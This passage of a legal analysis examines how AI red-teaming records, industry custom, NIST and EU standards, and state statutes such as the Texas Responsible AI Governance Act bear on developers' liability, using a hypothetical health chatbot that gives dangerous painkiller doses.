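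Few jurors could interpret a test log unaided, so both sides would probably call experts. Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert for either side may not meet that standard if they have only the headline failure rate, or if they treat 500 hostile attempts as a random sample of patients' questions.

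Rule 407 bars using a safety measure to prove negligence or a defect only if the company took the measure after the injury in the case. Engineers added the filter to version 4 in March, before the liver injury in May, so the rule does not exclude it and either side can use it. If the company adds a second filter in June, the patient injured in May can use that filter only for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a better filter was feasible if the company denies it. The rule does not restrict someone injured in July from using the June filter, because the company added it before that injury.

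Rule 407 also may not cover tests that a company runs after an injury. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule excludes evidence of a repair, but not of the study of what went wrong that preceded it. California has a similar rule on repairs, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state rule does not apply to strict products liability.

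### Testing led by lawyers

A company may hope to keep unwelcome results confidential by having its lawyers run the tests. Attorney-client privilege, one of two protections that could apply, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A lawyer's memo on whether certain answers break the law is probably privileged, but the plaintiff can ask an engineer under oath whether the model gave dangerous doses in testing.

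The work product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representative, including a consultant, prepares in anticipation of litigation. Courts have often had to rule on whether it covers reports on data breaches. The leading example is *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia decided in June 2020.

Capital One had a standing contract with the security firm Mandiant. Under a January 2019 statement of work, Mandiant would respond to any cyberattack and write a report, and the bank paid for this from a fund for "business critical" expenses. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach, hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The work and payment terms were the same, but Mandiant would now take directions from the lawyers and send its report to them. The report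 later went to the bank's board and accountant, four regulators and about 50 employees. Customers who had sued over the breach asked for the report.

The court used a two-part test, and the bank had the burden of proof. First, litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which it clearly was. Second, the bank had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the litigation. The bank failed to show this because Mandiant had already promised the same work under the earlier contract. The report's wide circulation also suggested that the bank needed it for business reasons.

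Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a security firm on call. The court answered that companies could protect a report by using a different firm, scope of work or team. Target and Experian had already protected their reports with similar arrangements. Target ran an ordinary investigation alongside the one for its lawyers, and a court protected the lawyers' investigation after examining the documents privately. In Experian's case, Mandiant's earlier work for the company was separate, and Experian's own response team had not received the full report.

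Routine red teaming before a release would probably fail both parts of the *Capital One* test. The federal appeals court precedent that governed that case protects documents about an actual claim, or about a potential claim "following an actual event" that could reasonably lead to a lawsuit. Before release, the model has usually not hurt anyone. Some other courts are more flexible about timing, but the company would still have to show that it would not have run much the same test without the prospect of a lawsuit. DLA Piper advises companies to build red teaming into product design, repeat it regularly and budget for it as a necessary part of development. This is good engineering advice, but a company that follows it will struggle to argue that it tested because of litigation.

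The *Capital One* test also makes it hard for one document to be both work product and a business record under Rule 803(6). A business record is one the company makes routinely, while work product is one it would not have made in that form without the prospect of litigation. A developer should therefore decide in advance what each document is for. It could keep an ordinary test log that it expects to use in court, and have its lawyers write a separate memo on legal risk that few people see and that it does not plan to use there.

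### Relying on a report while withholding it

A company can't offer a report as proof of its care and also refuse to show it to the other side. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), the Second Circuit held that a defendant who testifies that he believed his conduct was lawful cannot use privilege to hide what his lawyers told him about it.

Judges have disagreed about how much a company must say before it loses the privilege. Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022. OpenAI had given "non-use" as a reason, but claimed privilege over its reasons for the deletion. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce its lawyers' communications about the deletion. According to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, one of her three grounds was that OpenAI had put its good faith at issue by denying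 that it had infringed willfully. She thought it irrelevant that OpenAI did not plan to rely on any particular privileged communication, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

In February 2026, District Judge Stein (2026) reversed her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He found that OpenAI had neither disclosed privileged material nor changed its position on what was privileged, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). A company can therefore deny bad intent without necessarily having to disclose privileged material.

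A developer that relies on its tests does much more than deny the claim against it. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer in the *Raine* case, in which the company states that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard shows "GPT-4o passed that testing." If OpenAI argues this at trial, the family can fairly ask for the prompts, grades and overrides behind the scorecard. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that deliberately discloses part of its privileged material in a federal case may have to disclose more on the same subject if fairness requires the court to consider the disclosed and withheld material together. A developer that published three good test reports and withheld a bad one as privileged would risk being ordered to disclose the bad one.

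A record handed over in a lawsuit can stay confidential. Capital One had to produce Mandiant's report under a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it. A red-team log may contain trade secrets or a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, so a court could restrict it to the lawyers and experts in the case.

Deleting the log is much riskier. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant evidence. If a federal court finds that it destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that those records were unfavorable.

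### Whether liability discourages testing

Plaintiffs can use a developer's test records to prove that it knew of a danger, as with the March 3 page, and that its model can cause that kind of harm. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive, but regulators in many dangerous industries counter it by requiring tests and reports. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI development.

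Strict liability would not solve the problem, and could make it worse. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer is deciding whether to release its newest model for anyone to download. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what people do with it. If people download the model and someone uses it in a cyberattack, the victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Under either kind of liability, the developer has a reason to prefer the release that leaves less evidence. But in a negligence suit, a jury could blame the developer for choosing the riskier release without a good reason.

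Tort law already offers a partial answer, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by an insulation worker with asbestosis, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it in proportion to the danger. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan quotes, a Pennsylvania court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it. Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable company would have discovered. If the health chatbot's developer had never tested doses, a jury could still find that an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

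This answer has two gaps. First, the plaintiff must prove that the missing test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows what the test would have found. Courts sometimes ease this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The second gap is punitive damages, because conscious disregard of a danger is harder to prove against a company that never looked than against one that found a failure and did little about it.

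Inside a company, the incentives may be better than this suggests. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that good testing offers some protection against ruinous damages. That argument is much weaker under strict liability, because careful companies must pay damages too.

Legislatures could also use liability to discourage developers from remaining ignorant of harm they cause. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. After certain catastrophes, officers and directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired independent investigators.

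The opposite approach is to protect companies that look for problems and report them. Companies have asked courts to create a privilege for self-criticism, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought his ship's safety committee minutes from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other incentives to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits.

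Congress gave hospitals more protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can report errors to specialist organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's reports of dangerous failures to an outside body while leaving the original test logs open to plaintiffs. Developers would then have less reason to hide failures from each other and the government. But the law would do less to encourage testing, because developers most fear having to disclose the logs. Protecting the logs as well would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence, and a developer could hardly expect to use protected logs in its own defense.

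Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can outweigh frontier developers' incentive not to investigate the risks of their models. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require them to investigate, and should give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly.

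## Industry practice and technical standards as a measure of care

A complete and accurate record shows only what a developer did. A jury must still decide whether that was enough, and the developer's simplest argument will be that it tested as much as its competitors. Courts take this argument seriously, but under the leading case, which involved two tugboats, they don't let an industry set its own standard of care.

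### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow of three off New Jersey.

The weather bureau broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong," but the masters of the two tugs missed it because their radios weren't working. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

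Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand (1932) held in *The TJ Hooper* that the tugs were liable for lacking proper radio receivers, even though most tug companies had not adopted them. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires.

Hand did not need so broad a principle to decide the case. He found "no custom at all" on radios, because one company supplied them and the others left that to their crews. He could therefore hold that the one company was right and the others "too slack." A good receiver was also cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of barges had no other way to get the forecast.

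AI developers are similarly divided today. Some test their models with people and programs that adapt their attacks after each refusal, while others run a fixed list of known attacks. A court could follow Judge Learned Hand and hold that the first group is right. That holding would be easier to justify for a cheap precaution, such as repeating old attacks on a new version of a model, than for hosting six outside testers at the company.

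Hand also needed evidence that a radio would have made a difference. He relied on the decisions of the masters of four tows that took shelter, whom he regarded as impartial experts deciding in the same circumstances. If two rivals of the health chatbot's developer had found the same dosing failures and switched off dosing advice, the injured patient could use their decisions as similar evidence.

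Either side can use industry custom as evidence. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, a tenant was hurt by ordinary glass in a bathtub enclosure at a time when shatterproof glass was becoming standard. New York's highest court held that a jury could weigh that practice against the landlord, although it ordered a new trial for other reasons. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run should expect that a jury may weigh the omission against it.

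### Nomura and the other banks

On appeal, Nomura mainly argued that it had checked its mortgages as other banks did. The Second Circuit agreed that other banks also checked loans only once, before buying them, and paid outside firms to do it, and that many underwriters did no checking of their own. The evidence conflicted on whether Nomura's method of identifying risky loans was standard. Several other banks used the same program, but Nomura's head of checking had warned colleagues that theirs was "a non industry standard approach."

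The court called industry custom "highly persuasive" but rejected Nomura's argument because Nomura had pointed only to the practices that matched the industry's, without claiming that its conduct as a whole did. Even full compliance would not have been enough, because before the financial crisis a small group of banks had been "racing to the bottom" to set the lowest possible standards for themselves.

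According to the court, custom is weaker evidence when a few companies control the practice and when no court has previously approved it. Both conditions apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They apply much less to the thousands of clinics and shops that deploy those models, so a small deployer could rely on common practice with more confidence, at least on the question of who controls it.

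However, it isn't clear that competition is driving AI developers to lower their standards. The parents in *Raine* allege that OpenAI rushed its testing, but by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The Second Circuit also repeated an earlier warning that courts "will not lightly presume an entire industry negligent." It knew of only two other federal decisions that had denied a defendant a trial on the reasonable care defense in Section 12.

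The financial industry had urged the court to rule the other way. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, argued in *FHFA v. Nomura Holding America Inc* (2015), a brief filed jointly with a bank association, that a jury should have decided whether Nomura was careful. Cote herself had found evidence that Nomura met or exceeded industry norms "in some respects." The groups warned that her ruling would impose "unprecedented risks and burdens."

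This is a good argument for letting a jury decide, since reasonableness is normally a jury question, as the Second Circuit also said. But the words "in some respects" were a problem for Nomura, because a bank can follow custom in hiring outside graders and still ignore their findings. The brief also cited a Massachusetts judge who had declined to follow Cote. The Second Circuit noted that this judge sent some defendants to trial but ruled against another without one.

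The industry's argument would work better for an AI developer in an ordinary negligence case, where the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Evidence that the developer tested as thoroughly as its competitors will often be enough to get the question of reasonable care to a jury, though the jury may still find against the developer.

### Why accountants get more deference

Judge McLean seems at first to have taken a different view in *BarChris*. He said that courts should not hold accountants to a higher standard than their own profession recognizes. The auditors lost anyway, because their review fell below that standard. Still, under this approach, an accountant who meets the profession's standard is much safer from liability than a tug owner who does what other tug owners do.

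The difference seems justified, because a professional standard binds members and doesn't just describe what most of them do. Accountants write their standards before anyone knows which audits will lead to lawsuits. They must pass exams on them and can lose their licenses for ignoring them. The public board that inspects auditors also sets the standards for auditing listed companies, which makes it harder for firms to lower them when clients complain about the cost.

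Courts generally let medical custom define what a careful doctor does, but even a real profession can lose this deference. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later decisions citing the case, includes an unusual exception, *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely give patients under 40 the simple, harmless test for glaucoma, but Washington's supreme court held that they should have and found the defendants negligent as a matter of law.

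AI red teaming has skilled practitioners but few of these features. It has no licensing requirement, no general examination, and no board that can discipline a red team for testing too little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it "an evolving practice." A developer can call an expert to testify about what good red teams do, but another expert may disagree, and the court would have no agreed text to resolve the dispute.

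### What NIST and the European Union ask for

The closest things to an agreed text are two sets of voluntary documents. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organization to apply them as its needs and resources allow. A companion document of 2024, the Generative AI Profile, adds just over 200 suggested actions. Several of them concern red teaming:

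- Plan regular adversarial testing, including tests of whether the model can be turned against other systems or hijacked through prompt injection.
- Make sure the testers did not help to develop the model.
- Write down the instructions given to the testers.
- Share the results with whoever approves the release.
- Don't draw broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests.
- Record any risks that nobody could measure, and why.

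The profile also describes red teams made up of ordinary users, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI. It recommends expertise in the area where people will use the model.

These suggestions are sensible, but a weak test can satisfy most of them. Suppose the health chatbot's developer had asked two pharmacists from another department to try 20 questions each, written down their instructions and given the results to the head of product. The developer could claim to have followed nearly all of the suggestions. The advice about narrow tests would count against it, but NIST does not specify how many questions would have been enough.

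The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories promise to test these models rigorously and try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also use qualified, independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

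The Code is more specific about testers' qualifications and time than about the number of tests. It gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as three years of relevant work, and suggests that at least 20 working days would be adequate for most evaluations. If a developer gave its outside testers four days, that would look very short by comparison.

Auditing standards don't fix a sample size either. They require the auditor to work one out from the size of error that would matter, the errors expected and the acceptable risk of missing them.

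| Question | US auditing standards | NIST's profile | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to test | A method for choosing the sample size, and a duty to project errors in the sample onto the whole | No number and no method | No number, but tests must be scientifically rigorous |
| Who may test | Trained accountants, working for a registered firm | People with relevant expertise who did not develop the model | Teams with technical and subject expertise, with examples of qualifications |
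| What evidence to keep | Enough for an experienced auditor new to the job to understand the work, kept for seven years | Instructions to testers, and risks that nobody measured | A report to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |

Nomura's checks most lacked a requirement to project the errors found in a sample onto the whole population. An auditor who finds that 15% of a sample is bad can't remove those items and assume the rest are fine. Neither AI document contains an equally clear rule.

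Five random samples can help an official understand what an evaluation involved, but they are far too few to check its grades. Even if all five grades were correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of wrong grades would be 45%.

The documents may also cover a different danger from the one in the lawsuit. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four named risks, and a wrong dose of painkillers is not one of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hand faced a similar mismatch in the tug case. He found a federal statute on radio transmitters irrelevant because transmitters are for calling for help, while the case concerned receivers, which the tugs needed to hear the forecast.

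### The drafts of 2026

A detailed American standard for red teaming seemed likely in October 2023, when President Biden ordered NIST to help develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" (Carnegie Mellon University, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

NIST's main 2026 publications on evaluation focus on benchmarks rather than adversarial testing. One draft covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. ExecutiveGov reports that comments on the draft closed on March 31. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines on other types of evaluation later. NIST's *New Report* introduces a publication on the statistics of benchmark results. Both publications could help courts judge a reported failure rate, but a developer could follow them fully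 without testing its model against an attacker who adapts.

Another draft came out in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to design their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This may well produce better tests, since a hardware shop and a hospital face different risks. It also gives a court less to compare, because two careful companies could follow the same method and end up with quite different tests.

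The older framework is also being revised. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change among the agency's tasks. These changes don't directly concern red teaming, but a developer's lawyer could use them to argue that the framework partly reflects the priorities of whoever is in office. That argument would be harder to make about auditing standards.

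### Whether voluntary standards have legal force

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in the United States. It reasons that courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, and that NIST's framework is good evidence of what is reasonable because NIST is even-handed and consulted widely. Its main example is NIST's suggestion that developers plan how to halt a model that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading developers appeared to have no such plan, so the paper concludes that they may already be breaching their duty of care.

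Courts often let juries consider voluntary safety codes. In *Nomura*, the Second Circuit repeated its view that federal agencies are often better placed than courts to set standards of care, and drew on an SEC rule that did not exist when the banks sold the certificates. A plaintiff could cite that passage to argue that a judge should admit the NIST profile. The developer would answer that the SEC can make binding rules for securities, while NIST only advises AI companies.

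*The T.J. Hooper* supports the argument less than Kierans and colleagues suggest. Hand found no custom either way on carrying radios, though they describe going without one as common practice. More importantly, the case does not make anyone's recommendations binding. Hand weighed the radios' cost and reliability and the danger to the barges, and decided for himself that radios were necessary. A court that followed him would consider the same factors for a halting plan, and could conclude that NIST had recommended too much or too little.

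The plaintiff also has to prove causation. Kierans and colleagues write that a company would be liable for damage that follows from failing to make a halting plan. In the painkiller case, a written plan might not have changed the outcome, because the head of product knew about the five dangerous answers and had the power to delay release, but approved it anyway. A plan would matter more if a model had begun attacking other companies' computers and nobody on duty knew who was allowed to switch it off.

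Kierans and colleagues accept that voluntary standards are not automatically binding. Their claim about "legal force" is therefore right if the phrase means that a jury may hear about the standard and give it weight, but too strong if it means that departing from one of 200 suggestions is negligence.

A developer's compliance with the standard is likewise evidence of care, sometimes very good evidence, but it is not conclusive. The plaintiff can reply that the standard was vague, out of date or concerned with a different risk. Only a statute can turn compliance into something close to proof, and a few states have passed laws that reward companies for following NIST's framework.

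### When a company breaks its own rules

A company's own safety framework can be more specific than anything NIST has published. Suppose the health chatbot's developer had promised on its website not to release any version that gave a dangerous dose in more than 0.5% of hostile tests. Version 4 gave one in 1% of those tests, and the company released it anyway.

The patient's lawyer would call this an admission that 1% was too high, but New York courts would be cautious about accepting that argument. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man with Parkinson's disease lost his balance in the darkened opera house and fell onto a woman in the audience. In her suit against the opera, she relied on its internal rules about escorting latecomers to their seats. New York's highest court held that those rules went beyond ordinary care, so breaking them could not make the opera liable. If breaking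 such rules did create liability, a company could reduce its legal risk by having no rules, or by writing them so loosely that nobody could break them.

The patient would have to show that the 0.5% limit was roughly what ordinary care required and not an extra margin of safety. The company's internal documents might settle this. The limit would be good evidence of what a prudent developer would have done if the company's pharmacists chose it because they thought anything higher would be dangerous, but weak evidence if the marketing department chose it because a competitor advertised 1%.

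Even a strict limit can help the patient in other ways, because it shows that the company foresaw dangerous doses and thought it could reduce them further. The company would then struggle to argue that a lower rate was impossible. Nomura had a policy against buying loans with a final failing grade, yet it put hundreds of them into the certificates. The Second Circuit did not need the broken policy to reach its decision, but the policy makes it hard to believe that Nomura saw nothing wrong with those loans.

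Publishing the framework adds a risk because other people may rely on it. A clinic that chose the chatbot because of the 0.5% promise could sue for misrepresentation, and a state attorney general could call the promise deceptive. They would mainly need to show that the company didn't do what it had publicly said it would, and wouldn't have to prove that 0.5% was the right limit.

A company can change its framework for good reasons. For example, it may learn that its graders had been counting harmless answers as dangerous, which made the old limit stricter than intended. If it raises the limit in January, explains why and applies the new limit to every model, a jury may accept the change. The jury will be much harder to persuade if the company raised the limit from 0.5% to 2% the day after version 4 failed.

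## Statutes that give testing a legal effect

Texas enacted the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Act protects a defendant that discovers a violation of the Act through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing." This protection would not help a developer sued by someone its chatbot had injured, and several law firms have described it as broader than it is.

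### What counts as a violation in Texas

The Act's prohibitions are in Chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. Among other things, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Most of the prohibitions that apply to private companies depend on intent. One exception is that health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.

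Red teaming shows what a model does, which is seldom enough to establish what anyone intended. Suppose testers find that the health chatbot encourages a depressed user to stop eating. This serious failure violates the Act only if someone at the company intended it, and the evidence of that would be in emails and training instructions. Likewise, the developer needs no defense under the Act for the dangerous painkiller dose, because nobody meant the chatbot to recommend it.

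Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. If the company doesn't cure it, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

### Discovery without a duty to repair

Under Section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

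- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk management framework

The defense therefore depends on finding the violation, so careful testing that misses it does not establish the defense. Under Section 11, by contrast, an underwriter keeps its defense if it investigates reasonably and misses a fraud, but loses the defense if it discovers the fraud and sells the securities anyway.

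Section 552.105(e) does not require the company to repair what it finds. A year earlier, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) offered a similar defense to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. The first draft of the Texas Act resembled Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), so a court could infer that Texas legislators left out "cures" on purpose. The attorney general would answer that a company that continues the same conduct after discovering a violation knowingly commits new ones.

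The attorney general has another good argument against reading the text literally. He must notify a company before suing it, and his notice is arguably feedback from a person "who believes a violation has occurred." If the notice counted as feedback, every defendant could claim to have discovered its violation that way, and nobody would be liable. A court would almost certainly avoid that result, most simply by requiring the company to discover the violation before the notice arrives. A court that had read this condition into the provision might be more willing to add a duty to repair.

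The defense is more useful for tests of products already in use than for tests before release. The attorney general can't collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, so a company that finds and removes a violation before release has little need of the defense.

The Act also leaves open who must prove the discovery. Davis Polk calls the provision an affirmative defense, which would put the burden on the company. That seems right, since the company has the test records and only it gains from proving the point. But a company that uses the defense effectively concedes a violation, and the record it produces may help others sue it.

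Even if it did no testing, a company can also escape liability if another person used its system in a way the Act prohibits. This defense is weaker in negligence law, because courts have sometimes treated malicious users as foreseeable.

### The presumption of care and the NIST clause

Section 552.105(c) creates "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter." A company does not have to test anything to benefit from it. To rebut it, the attorney general would have to offer evidence of carelessness, and the company could answer with its red-team record. However, no other provision of Chapter 552 mentions reasonable care, and taking care does not excuse intentional discrimination. The presumption may be left over from the earlier draft, which would have regulated much more than intentional acts.

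Under the Act, following a recognized framework, such as NIST's, is a condition for relying on an internal review. It isn't a defense by itself, and a company that discovers a violation through red teaming doesn't need to follow any framework. Many commentators have misread this provision. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) presents compliance with the framework as a separate safe harbor, but its quotation of the clause ends with "an internal review process," which makes no sense on that reading. Davis Polk makes the same mistake, as does Vital and Clark's *Texas Enters the AI Sandbox with TRAIGA* (2025). A company that relied on their advice might follow the NIST profile carefully, never discover the violation, and have no defense.

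Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) also treats compliance as a defense, but adds that testing must be in "good faith," a condition that isn't in the Act. Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) reads the NIST clause correctly but describes the defense as protecting companies that "discover and cure" violations. This is prudent advice because a court might well require a repair, but that wording isn't in the Act.

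Texas has a "sandbox" program in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licenses. The Texas Legislature provided that the state can't waive the Act's main duties and prohibitions for participants, and that the attorney general can still pursue a participant that violates them. Morgan Lewis is therefore also wrong to suggest that participants needn't fear regulatory action for violating the Act.

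### A missing notice in Spanish

Suppose the chain of clinics operates in Texas and its patients ask the health chatbot about medicines their doctors have prescribed. The clinics must tell each patient about the AI no later than the day the service begins, except in an emergency. On April 6, testers pose as new patients and open 120 accounts, 80 in English and 40 in Spanish. The notice appears on all the English accounts but none of the Spanish ones. By then, 300 Spanish-speaking patients have used the chatbot without being told it is AI. Engineers restore the notice the next day, and the clinics write to all 300. In June, after a complaint, the attorney general sends the clinics a notice of violation.

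The Act doesn't specify whether this is one violation or 300. If each patient counts separately and the violations are curable, the penalty would be between $3 million and $3.6 million. The attorney general could argue that a missed deadline is uncurable, and if that argument succeeded, the penalty would be between $24 million and $60 million. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the Act doesn't explain which violations are uncurable, so the clinics would not want to rely only on the 60-day cure period.

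| What happened | Does the testing defense apply? |
|---|---|
| The clinics tested, found the fault and repaired it before the attorney general's notice | Yes, even if a court requires a repair |
| They found the fault in April but left it until August | Yes on the literal text, but the attorney general would argue that each patient after April 6 was a new, knowing violation |
| They tested only English accounts and found nothing | No, however thorough those tests were |
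| They tested only after the attorney general's notice | Probably not, because they learned of the fault from the notice |
| A patient who took a dangerous dose sues them for negligence | No, because she isn't suing under the Act |

In the first case, the clinics' record would need to show only the date, the accounts they opened and the results, which is much less than a jury would want to know in a negligence case. Nobody would have to decide whether 120 accounts were enough, because the testers found the fault.

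### Why the defense doesn't reach private suits

The defense is available only to a defendant "in an action under this section," which means an action by the attorney general. If the attorney general loses, licensing agencies can't impose sanctions under the Act, because a court must first find a violation. But an injured patient suing for negligence relies on the common law, and the Act does not change who must prove carelessness in such a suit.

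Under Section 552.101(b), the chapter gives private parties no right to sue over violations of the chapter "or any other law." This most naturally means that nobody can use the chapter to create a private claim, whether directly or through another law. A developer might argue that the last four words ban private suits, but it would be strange for a legislature to abolish negligence suits over AI in a clause about enforcement.

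The defense does not cover other suits by the state either. On October 23, 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), the two counts allege violations of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and of a law protecting children online. Neither count is under the AI Act. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

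The attorney general's choice of the deceptive practices law makes sense because the AI Act would have required him to give notice, wait 60 days and, for most claims, prove intent. The deceptive practices law also gives him strong powers to investigate before he sues, including the power to demand sworn testimony, according to Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026). OpenAI's test records could still be evidence of whether its safety statements were true, but finding a fault through red teaming would not give the company immunity.

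Texas is also asking the court to require OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for any new model, according to *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026). If the court agreed, outside testing would have a greater legal effect for OpenAI than anything in the AI Act, because the company couldn't release a model without the evaluator's approval.

### Colorado's repealed defense

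Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, and a company that met the law's detailed requirements received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. This presumption made more sense than the Texas one, because the Colorado law actually imposed a duty of care and companies had to meet specific requirements to receive the presumption.

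The testing defense was also stricter. A company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation, and that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and an international standard, or with an approved alternative. The defense and the presumption applied only in actions by the attorney general, and legislators stated that neither affected other claims.

No company ever used them. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. On April 27, the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright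 Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no presumption of care or testing defense, and complying with it is not a defense to claims under other laws. Testing still has legal consequences, because developers must tell deployers about a system's known risks and when not to use it. If a developer's testers find that a hiring tool marks down older applicants, the developer knows of that risk and must disclose it. Developers must also keep version identifiers, change logs and other compliance records for at least three years. A court could use these records to check whether the developer had tested the version that rejected an applicant.

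The new law excludes many chatbots. A chatbot that answers questions is exempt if it is neither marketed nor intended for making important decisions about people, and its terms of use forbid that use.

### Disclosure and certification in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about their safety work. The largest ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new model by the time they release it, including how they assessed those risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law gives developers a defense in injury suits for having tested their models.

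SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, but exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is closer to the reasonable care defense in Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act than anything in the Texas Act is. A developer accused of understating a risk could use its red-team record to show what it had checked and why it believed the statement.

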